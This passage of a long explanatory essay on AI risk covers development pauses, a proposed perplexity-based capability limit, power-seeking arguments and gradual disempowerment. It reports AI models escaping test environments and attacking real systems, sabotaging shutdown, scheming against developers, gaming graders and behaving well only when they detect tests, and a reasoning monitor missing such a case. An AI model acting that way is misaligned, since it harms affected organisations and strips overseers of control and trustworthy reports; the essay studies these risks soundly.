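| 60–90-day wait, for every new model | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The six-week delay shrinks to two or three days, presumably because Anthropic's other research continues, while a waiting period applies again with each new model. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain and thinks the one for the six-week delay is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Anthropic may lose much of its lead over competitors while the delay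 hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. The benefit would then come mainly from the security and alignment work Anthropic does in those weeks.

Users may lose less than six weeks' progress as well. A laboratory with a year's backlog of untested hypotheses can test those while it waits for a better model. The hundred job applicants lose nothing as a group if AI that would have improved all their applications comes later. Users lose more when AI was the slowest step in their work, as it might be for a programmer trying to repair a flaw before hackers find it.

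Much longer delays would be harder to defend this way. Lifland argues that making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years of slowdown, and wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments seek an international agreement. Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes that companies can build it safely. During a slowdown as long as Lifland thinks necessary, people could die of diseases from which a stronger AI might have helped them recover. But if Amodei is wrong about how soon safety is possible, people could lose control before they enjoy most of the benefits.

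Altman is wary of people who would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". But OpenAI voluntarily paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. The company says the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Constantin.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman want AI companies to share such costs by agreeing to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before its models passed each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, so the ability to monitor AI would be the minimum control that Altman and Brockman want to keep.

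To measure progress towards a threshold, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which Pachocki proposed a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the abilities of modern AI come mostly from training a model to predict a vast body of text. Perplexity shows how well it predicts text that it did not see in training:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words), and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The sum runs over all N tokens. A model that gives every correct token a 50% probability has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. OpenAI tested its models on its own internal source code, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI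 will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). That corresponds to about 2.7 equally likely tokens.

Developers can calculate perplexity for any language model without first deciding which abilities are dangerous. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, calls it a natural metric for setting limits. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it misses the improvements developers make after pretraining. By OpenAI's figures, perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A cap set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have prevented very little of that progress. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and use different test texts, so their scores are hard to compare.

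Perplexity also describes the model rather than the people who have to monitor it. A company could report a log-perplexity of 0.5 without anyone knowing whether its staff could still follow the model's work. Someone would have to test whether people get worse at catching a model's mistakes or hidden aims as perplexity falls.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". He has grounds for this, because Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, finds it comical that the head of one of the largest AI companies worries about the speed of AI as if he could do nothing about it. Altman and Brockman answer that a company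 acting alone would fall behind less careful ones. That is a reason for shared rules, but it doesn't justify leaving the first limit undefined.

A limit that moves can still be a real limit. Drug regulators don't cap the number of medicines, but they regularly reject new ones because the maker hasn't shown that they are safe. This works because the regulator is independent of the drug company and can refuse approval. Downes would be right if each AI company judged its own safeguards.

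The proposal also lets the limit rise as people become more capable, so AI that made people better at monitoring AI would allow companies to build stronger AI. OpenAI would then have a reason to care about what its users learn as well as what they produce. But today's AI could easily make people worse at monitoring it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had used AI did worst at finding errors in code.

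## Losing control to AI systems that act against human wishes

People's ability to monitor AI matters most if an AI might act against their wishes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a sufficiently capable AI could leave humanity powerless without bearing it any ill will. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, examined the argument step by step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). In outline, it has five premises:

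1. Some AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Power helps with most goals, so these systems will have a reason to seek it.
3. Training does not reliably give AI systems the goals their developers intend.
4. Some of these systems will become able to gain a great deal of power.
5. People will not be able to take it back.

Critics dispute all five.

### Goals and power

In this argument, an AI pursues a goal if it chooses actions because they bring some result closer. Some philosophers object that a system can't have goals unless it cares what happens, and that caring requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales replies that developers might one day build systems that do care, and that a system may not need to care to be dangerous. A chess program doesn't care whether it wins, but it still takes its opponent's queen. Developers have a commercial reason to build AI that pursues goals, since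 customers want agents that keep working until the job is done.

Money, computing power, access to other systems and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Suppose Ruth told her agent to make as much money as it could, with no limit and no end date. It would always have a use for more capital and a reason to stop her from replacing it. But most jobs are smaller. An agent that has one minute to advise her on selling some shares gains nothing by taking over a bank. Bales calls the first kind of goal broadly scoped and the second narrowly scoped, and thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will develop broadly scoped goals.

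Systems with narrow goals could still cause trouble if there were many of them. Bales compares systems that each take a small amount of some resource to locusts, which together can strip a field. If seizing control were easy enough, a coalition of systems might also agree to do it and share the benefits, even if none of them needed much. That would take a great deal of power and coordination. Capable agents therefore seem likely to sometimes seek more power than their users want them to have, but it is much less certain that they will seek it without limit.

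### What training rewards

Developers reward a language model's behaviour and hope it learns the intended goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. Ruth's agent could go wrong in a similar way if its developer rewarded it whenever customers liked their monthly report, because customers may like a report that hides a loss as much as one from a month without losses.

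This problem can remain even when a language model understands what people mean. A modern model told to make paperclips can tell that nobody wants the whole planet turned into paperclips, but it can still aim at something other than what people want, as a con artist does.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn to seek the approval of their grader, the software or model that scores their answers. In one example, a user asks an OpenAI model for a random odd number, but a stray note in the request suggests that a grader will reward even ones, and the model answers 4.

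One odd answer proves little, so the researchers, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, designed a controlled comparison. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a single training run, and trained two copies of each on invented papers and news articles. From these, the first copy learned that graders prefer one style of computer code and that the user or the developer prefers another. The second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then calculated

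grader gap = r₁ − r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are how often the first and second copies use the style that the first copy's grader prefers. If the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that ignores these preferences has a gap near zero, and one that sides with the user or developer has a negative gap.

The gap grew as training went on. When the researchers set users against developers and left the grader out, the gap between the two stayed small. The model's honesty also came to depend on the grader. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. What it had learned about the grader affected whether it kept that promise much more in the late version than in the early one. A model like this could pass every honesty test because it expects honesty to score well, then lie when it doesn't expect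 to be scored.

The researchers used versions of o3 without safety training, so the results don't show how often released models behave this way. The effect also may not occur in all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

Other experiments show that a habit of cheating could spread to other harmful behavior. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic trained on many tasks it could pass by cheating. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its closed environment and attacked other systems to steal an answer key. It also gave help with weapons. Anthropic left the loopholes in on purpose, to imitate a developer who made little effort to close them, so a careful developer should get a better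 model. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models played four games with different kinds of loophole and often learned to exploit them without being told to.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during training. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. For example, if a model makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over ten kinds of task, it has 1,000 attempts to learn the right method for each kind. If the same attempts are spread over 1,000 kinds, it has only ten for each. In both cases, it can practise working out what the grader wants in all 10,000 attempts.

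*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier, simpler model of the same process. In that model, enough variety in training lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start. But this result depends on the assumptions that thinking about the grader helps on average, and that this skill carries over between tasks at least as well as more direct methods do. Doing what the user meant also works across many tasks, so varied training might favour that instead if graders rarely rewarded anything else.

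### Whether AI could gain power and keep it

An AI that seeks power needs more than intelligence to get it. People decide which systems may move money or operate weapons, and they can require years of good performance first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect important institutions to adopt AI slowly, and they think a system that badly misread its instructions would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it a major one.

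But many users already give agents wide access to avoid repeated permission requests. Bales also describes how AI systems could come to outnumber people and work throughout the economy and the armed forces, in which case people would have voluntarily handed them much of their power. A good record in minor jobs is reassuring only if a system will behave the same way in major ones, and a model that behaves well because it is being graded might not.

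If AI systems did seize power, people might take it back by cutting the electricity to data centres, or by using AI systems that still obeyed them against those that didn't. Bales thinks even weaker systems might narrow the gap between people and the AI systems in power. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent training from human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, is less hopeful. In lectures in Toronto in November, he said that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then tried to shut it down, an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble.

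Switching AI off could also do great harm. A country that relied on AI to run its hospitals and food deliveries would face the same problem as the hospital that dismissed its booking staff, but far more people would suffer. The government might hesitate while the AI gained more power. Both arguments are forecasts, and they depend on nobody acting until the AI is already powerful.

### What people would lose

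Bales argues that even if an AI gained great power and kept it, people would not necessarily lose any. The argument that AI would seek power is about power to act, which, unlike power over others, one party can gain without anyone else losing it. To conclude that humanity would lose out, one would also have to show that AI would either seek power over people or use its power to act in ways that harm them.

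Bales gives two reasons an AI might want power over people: to use their work, and to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. These reasons apply only if its abilities fall in a middle range, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker AI couldn't control people, and a much stronger one wouldn't need their work or be threatened by them. AI might pass through this range as it improves, or the range might not exist, if any AI able to control people could also ignore them.

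Force would also have to work better for the AI than trade. An AI that attacked people would risk retaliation, whereas one that paid them would get their work and give them a reason to keep it running. Countries often weigh force against trade with their neighbours in the same way, though they don't always choose trade.

Bales considers what each form of disempowerment would require.

| Form of disempowerment | How AI could cause it | What would make it more likely |
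|---|---|---|
| Domination | Controlling people to use their work or prevent interference | Abilities in the middle range, and force that works better than trade |
| Incapacitation | Taking the land, energy and other resources that people need to live well | Broad goals that more resources always serve |
| Disenfranchisement | Deciding how civilisation develops | Broad goals, and control of most resources |

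Pettit holds that power over people counts as domination even when it is unused. Bales thinks AI systems that were numerous, highly capable and in charge of the economy and the armed forces would probably dominate people in this sense, even if they never interfered.

An AI that sought ever more energy might take what people need to live even if they were neither useful nor a threat to it, so incapacitation doesn't depend on the middle range. Disenfranchised people might still live comfortably, as in the self-governing towns, if AI systems took the rest of the galaxy but left them the Earth. The AI systems might leave it because they cared somewhat about people, or because people had weapons that made an attack too risky.

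The most radical outcomes therefore depend on extremely strong assumptions: that AI systems are far more capable than people, have unlimited goals and don't care about human welfare. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if these assumptions hold, but he finds the arguments for the assumptions speculative. AI has become much more capable since he wrote this in 2024. That makes the assumption about capability more plausible, but an AI can become more capable without acquiring broader goals.

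### Four incidents in security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left it connected. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits.

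| Model | What it did | How it interpreted the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
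| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth; the model had been unable to abort its task |

Anthropic had disclosed three of the cases in July and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It now also blames the models for interpreting the evidence in ways that justified continuing and for being willing to do harm to finish a task. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged more possible harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model may have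 stopped by luck, since it continued its attack in most reruns.

The incidents are good evidence that current models can pursue a goal persistently, because each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. They also show power-seeking on a very small scale. Mythos 5 looked for money when it needed to pay for something, but only to complete the exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. It also searched 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious.

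This makes it hard to see the incidents as attempts at a takeover. However, Anthropic was investigating its own products, and a model's stated reasons may differ from what drives its behaviour. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which may settle some of these doubts.

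Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had also disclosed, nine days earlier, that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute's testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of actions they had not authorised.

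These events could give Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since the models failed in exercises before anyone put them in charge of something vital. But Anthropic's usual tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Its monitoring systems also had mixed results when it later ran them on the records. New monitors designed to block harmful actions immediately were reliable at catching them. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

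Newer models do better, but still not well. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always wrote first that their environment was simulated. They were right this time, so it is unclear what they would have done on the real internet.

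### Exceeding instructions, resisting correction and lasting loss of control

An AI can exceed its instructions without resisting correction. Ruth's agent would exceed them if it borrowed money in her name to invest, but she could still tell it to repay the loan and stop. It would be resisting correction if it hid the loan from her or changed her password so that she couldn't stop it. She would have lost control for good only if neither she nor her bank nor a court could ever stop it.

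AI models have clearly exceeded their instructions on real systems, but the evidence that they resist correction comes mainly from tests. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight, and some of the models tried to end their task. However, Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, reported in 2025 that some OpenAI models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their work, sometimes even when instructed to allow shutdown. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarises tests from 2024 in which OpenAI's o1 model schemed, meaning it covertly pursued a goal that conflicted with its developers'. These tests included opportunities to disable oversight.

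Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, advised caution about such tests in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and saw human traits in animals that may not have had them. A model told to pursue a goal at all costs may just be following that instruction when it disables a monitor. This criticism applies less to the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, which had control groups and did not depend on interpreting what a model wrote about its motives.

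More recent models misbehave much less in Apollo Research's tests. GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra also mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, when asked whether it was in a test, greeted "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". A model that behaves well only because it detects a test can get the same results as an aligned model.

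No AI has yet caused a lasting loss of human control. After the four incidents, Anthropic told the affected organisations, added new tests and tightened security. But it did not find the Opus 4.6 case, which took place in January, until August. An AI that intended to entrench itself could have used those seven months to do so, even though people could have stopped it at any time.

### How likely a takeover is

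Christiano began his Toronto lectures by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems that pursue goals would "call the shots", as humans do today, and even Donald Trump would have no more chance of stopping them than an ordinary person has of stopping the American armed forces. People would be both disenfranchised and dominated. Christiano thinks many would probably die.

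He puts the risk over the next year at about 10%, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) adds that his figure for three years assumes that AI companies take no proactive steps. If the risk stayed at 10% a year, it would reach only

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

after three years. To reach 50%, it would have to rise to about 25% in each of the second and third years. His estimates therefore imply that the danger is growing quickly, unless the difference comes from assuming that companies do nothing. He said the last three to six months had looked roughly as one would expect shortly before something really bad, according to Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*.

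Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 was much lower. He divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

That is a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% the following year. The result depends heavily on small differences in judgement. Giving every step 90% produces a risk of 53%, while giving every step 50% produces less than 2%. Dividing an argument into more steps can also make its conclusion look unlikely, if people don't raise their estimates for later steps enough when they assume the earlier ones are true.

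Other well-informed people think the danger is small or don't put a number on it. In 2023, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative and expect AI's effects to unfold over decades.

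Christiano's timetable depends on rapid progress, for which there is good evidence. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double ten times in three years, from a week's work to about twenty years' work. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still expect hospitals, banks and armies to take much longer to trust AI with important decisions. Their argument is weaker if an AI can break into systems that nobody gave it access to, as several did this year. But to take over, an AI would have to keep what it gained while people tried to stop it, and none of those models attempted this.

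## Losing influence gradually while every AI does its job

People could also lose their influence without any AI trying to take it. Suppose Ruth's brother opens his café between an insurance company and a tax office, and sells most of his coffee to their clerks. The insurer replaces its clerks with AI agents that settle a claim in minutes, and the tax office soon does the same. Every agent does what its owner wants. But the clerks have lost their wages, the café has lost most of its customers, and the insurer and the government can now manage without people they used to need.

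In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that changes like these, repeated throughout society, could leave humanity permanently unable to shape its own future. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, without any AI revolting.

### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and states produce much of what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will. People steer them partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that none of these institutions could run without people. A café owner has to make coffee that his customers like, and his customers have money because some employer needs their work. In the United States, workers' pay has been about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending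 is around 70%.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. AI could eventually do nearly all mental work, including any new jobs that appear. Workers would then no longer receive most of the money, so companies would have less reason to make what workers want. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, though, wages rise for a while as AI spreads, then collapse before it has taken over the last tasks.

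In the milder outcome they describe, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, which Bales would call incapacitation.

Culture has depended on people too. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread from person to person. Harmful ones can spread widely, but a belief that ruins the people who hold it eventually runs out of people to pass it on. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a belief could spread even if it ruined everyone who held it. They give an early example, "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts entered the training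 data of later models. A short prompt could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. The example is modest, since people did most of the spreading, and they did it because they found Sydney entertaining.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, as Ball also argues. Kulveit and colleagues add that officials and police officers use their own judgement and sometimes refuse orders. They also attribute some of the growth of democracy to states' need for people. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education while they were autocracies, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped both become democracies two generations later.

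### A state that no longer lives on wages

Imagine a government that raises $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from taxes on wages. Over twenty years, AI takes over most paid work. Wage taxes fall to $10 billion, while taxes on AI profits rise enough to keep the total at $100 billion. The table shows how three events would affect the government's budget before and after the change.

| Event | When wages bring in $60 billion | When wages bring in $10 billion |
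|---|---|---|
| Training that costs $1 billion and raises wages by 5% | Gains $2 billion | Loses $0.5 billion |
| A two-week general strike | Loses $2.3 billion | Loses $0.4 billion |
| One worker in ten emigrates | Loses $6 billion in taxes | Loses $1 billion in taxes |

At the start, the government would pay for the training even if it cared only about its budget, but twenty years later it would pay only if it cared about the workers or needed their votes. The effect of emigration on the budget changes even more. If the government spends $4 billion a year on schools, hospitals and pensions for the emigrants and their families, their leaving would cost it $2 billion a year at the start but save it $3 billion a year at the end.

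Citizens can still vote, and a government that faces a fair election has as much reason to please them as before. But they have less power over it if it stops holding fair elections. If it postponed one and the whole country stopped work for two weeks in protest, the government would lose less than half a percent of its revenue. Soldiers and police might still refuse to support it, unless AI had replaced them too.

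The government might keep treating people well, especially if AI made the country so rich that generosity cost little. Its citizens would then be much like the comfortable citizen with good housing and no vote. They would still have elections, but their comforts would depend increasingly on the government's goodwill.

Raising taxes on wages wouldn't prevent the change. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, give a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of GDP that a government can collect from wages:

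(1 − α) / (1 + ε × (1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1 and workers receive 60% of all income, the government can collect at most 37.5% of GDP from them. If workers receive 10%, the maximum falls to about 9%.

Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study a tax on the tokens that AI models process. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to sales to final users, so the government would still need people who could afford AI. But if most of those people lived on state benefits, the government would largely be taxing its own payments.

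### Oil states

The nearest existing comparison is with oil-funded governments, which political scientists call rentier states because they live on rents from a resource and depend less on taxing their citizens. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Irwin and colleagues draw the same comparison and name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman.

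Some oil states have stayed democratic, however, so a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes won't necessarily stop listening to them. If voters can already remove their government when the oil money arrives, they can also decide how to spend it, and they have a strong reason to defend that right. A democracy may therefore be much better off if it decides who will receive the income from AI while its government still depends on taxes from wages than if it waits.

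But even a democratic oil state needs people to teach, nurse, police the streets and run the ministries. If AI did that work too, citizens would lose a kind of influence they have kept in oil states, so the survival of these democracies is only partly reassuring.

The comparison may also exaggerate how free a government would be. An oil well stays where it is, but Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational technology companies can move their profits to countries with lower taxes. A government that relied on AI profits for revenue might have to listen to a handful of companies almost as carefully as it once listened to millions of workers.

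### How a loss in one place spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that could let healthy institutions make up for failing ones can also do harm. If the insurer stops paying wages, voters can tax it and share out the money. But the insurer could also spend some of what it saves by replacing its clerks on lobbying against any rule that would make it take them back. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking.

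Even if state benefits replaced the clerks' wages, the clerks would lose influence over the government, because they would depend on its money and it would no longer need their taxes. If the government also protected people from manipulative AI content, it would gain more say over what they read as their influence over the government declined.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, a 2026 paper, describes how the loss could become permanent. Institutions delegate more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow and expensive. People get less practice at making those decisions and eventually can't contest them. They keep the vote and their formal authority, but that authority is no longer effective. Each step is plausible, and trials of programmers and students show that people can lose skill, or fail to gain it, when AI does the work. But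 the paper offers an argument and no data, and a country has more ways to keep a skill alive than one person does.

### Why each step can be a gain

The insurer, the tax office and the voters may all have good reasons for what they do. Suppose a town has 100 firms, and each could save $1 million a year by replacing its clerks with AI. The clerks spend all their wages at these firms, an equal amount at each. A firm that replaces its clerks saves $1 million and loses only $10,000 in sales as a result. If all 100 do so, each saves $1 million and loses $1 million in sales. But no firm would do better by keeping its clerks, because it would save nothing and still lose $990,000 in sales when the other firms replaced theirs.

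In a real economy, the owners would spend or invest what they saved, so total sales needn't fall. But the town would produce more of what the owners wanted, such as data centres, and less of what the clerks wanted, such as coffee.

A ministry that uses AI may answer benefit claims in a day instead of six weeks. But it also loses the clerks who might have made an exception for a widow with the wrong form, or might have leaked an unlawful order. A voter who asks a model to compare the parties' tax plans may choose better than she would have alone. But if most voters ask the same few models, an error or bias in one of them can shift an election, whereas mistakes that voters make separately tend to cancel out.

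80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* observes that the first companies and politicians to rely on AI succeed, which encourages their rivals to follow. Later, a company's board might try to overrule its AI and see the share price fall because the AI had the better strategy. The directors still have the right to decide, but using that right has become expensive. Each decision to adopt AI can therefore empower whoever makes it, even though these decisions together leave people with less influence.

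### Who would own the machines

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that humanity as a whole would lose out. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but expects them to keep owning the capital. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all the income they produce still goes to people. Even if they did earn money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it.

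Paul Christiano had discussed a more general version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that people could copy anything an AI with its own aims could do to gain influence, if they had similar resources and AI that worked for them. If the other AI grew rich by building chip factories, people's AI could build them too. People who started with 90% of the world's wealth should then keep about 90% of the influence, however strange the economy became.

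The assumption can fail simply because people want to spend their money. Suppose people's wealth grows by 5% a year after they have paid for food, houses and holidays, while the wealth of AI systems, which need none of these, grows by 8%. After t years, people's share is

0.9 × 1.05ᵗ / (0.9 × 1.05ᵗ + 0.1 × 1.08ᵗ)

which comes to 69% after 50 years and 35% after 100. By then people would also be about 130 times richer than at the start, and many would happily accept that bargain. Christiano's assumption concerns influence over the distant future, though, and people who care mostly about their own lifetimes would gradually give that up.

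This calculation assumes that AI systems start with a tenth of the world's wealth. Davidson sees no reason why competition would give them that share. Ruth could let an agent invest for her unsupervised and still own every dollar it made. This is a good objection to the idea that AI systems would become owners, but it is weaker against the worry that owners would lose control of what they own, because Ruth already has trouble saying what her agent does with her money.

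Owning wealth at the start of a transformation may not be enough to keep power. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024) compares humanity to Britain's landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs because it owned land when factories were becoming more important. People with good AI advisers might choose better investments, but they could lose power to AIs, whereas the aristocrats lost it to other people.

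Ownership would protect some people much better than others. *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that from 1980 to 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, partly because they could hire better managers. If Ruth earned 4% a year on $50,000 and a billionaire earned 7%, her savings would triple in thirty years and his fortune would grow more than sevenfold. She would also depend more on the law than a worker does, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while someone who lives entirely on dividends has nothing if the government stops protecting her shares. Davidson agrees that a few people could end up with power, and thinks this is much more likely than everyone losing it.

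### Whether AI would warn people in time

If AI were truthful and did what people wanted, people could ask it what was likely to happen. Davidson points out that only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. None of them wants to become powerless, and their AI could warn them if they were about to. They would also have good reason to cooperate, because they deal with one another repeatedly. He guesses that if AI reliably did what people intended, all of humanity losing power would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

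It matters whom the AI serves. A tax office's AI might serve the office rather than the minister or the public. Most institutions already constrain the people who nominally run them. The British king has a revenue service that collects taxes in his name, but he can't set the rates or spend the money, so his authority is formal but not effective. Yet the monarchy is a poor example of quiet decline, because British kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed.

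A warning is also little use to someone who would lose too much by acting on it. If one insurer lets AI make every decision and its rival waits a week for the directors' approval, the first may win most of the customers, even if both boards know that letting AI decide means giving up control. A law that made every insurer wait would solve this within one country. Across countries, governments would have to agree on such a law, and each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement.

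People may not want the warning, either. Davidson describes a world with about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify this choice. People who insist on truthful AI start fewer companies, and their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Sharma and colleagues' results give this some support, since users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs. But Davidson finds his own scenario only somewhat plausible. He expects people to use AI to improve AI, so mildly flawed systems would either help correct those flaws or turn out to be flawed enough to cause the more familiar kind of takeover.

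### Resistance and adaptation

A slow loss gives people time to respond, and Davidson thinks they will understand the problem far better once it has begun. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, adds that people rarely accept such changes quietly. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the loss worse but leave out feedback that would slow it.

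The difference can be decisive. Suppose people lose ten points of influence over the economy, and every point lost leads, through politics and culture, to the loss of g more. The total loss is

10 + 10g + 10g² + … = 10 / (1 − g)

as long as g is between −1 and 1. If g is 0.5, the loss doubles to 20 points, and if g is 0.9, it reaches 100. If people react to each point lost by winning back half a point, g is −0.5 and the total is less than 7. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which g is positive, and Jedlička describes forces that could make it negative. Neither estimates its size.

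Jedlička's historical evidence is mixed. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. These revolts show that people resist, but Jedlička concedes that their direct effects were often short-lived. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI could change that. If writers wait to strike until AI can write the scripts, they will have much less bargaining power.

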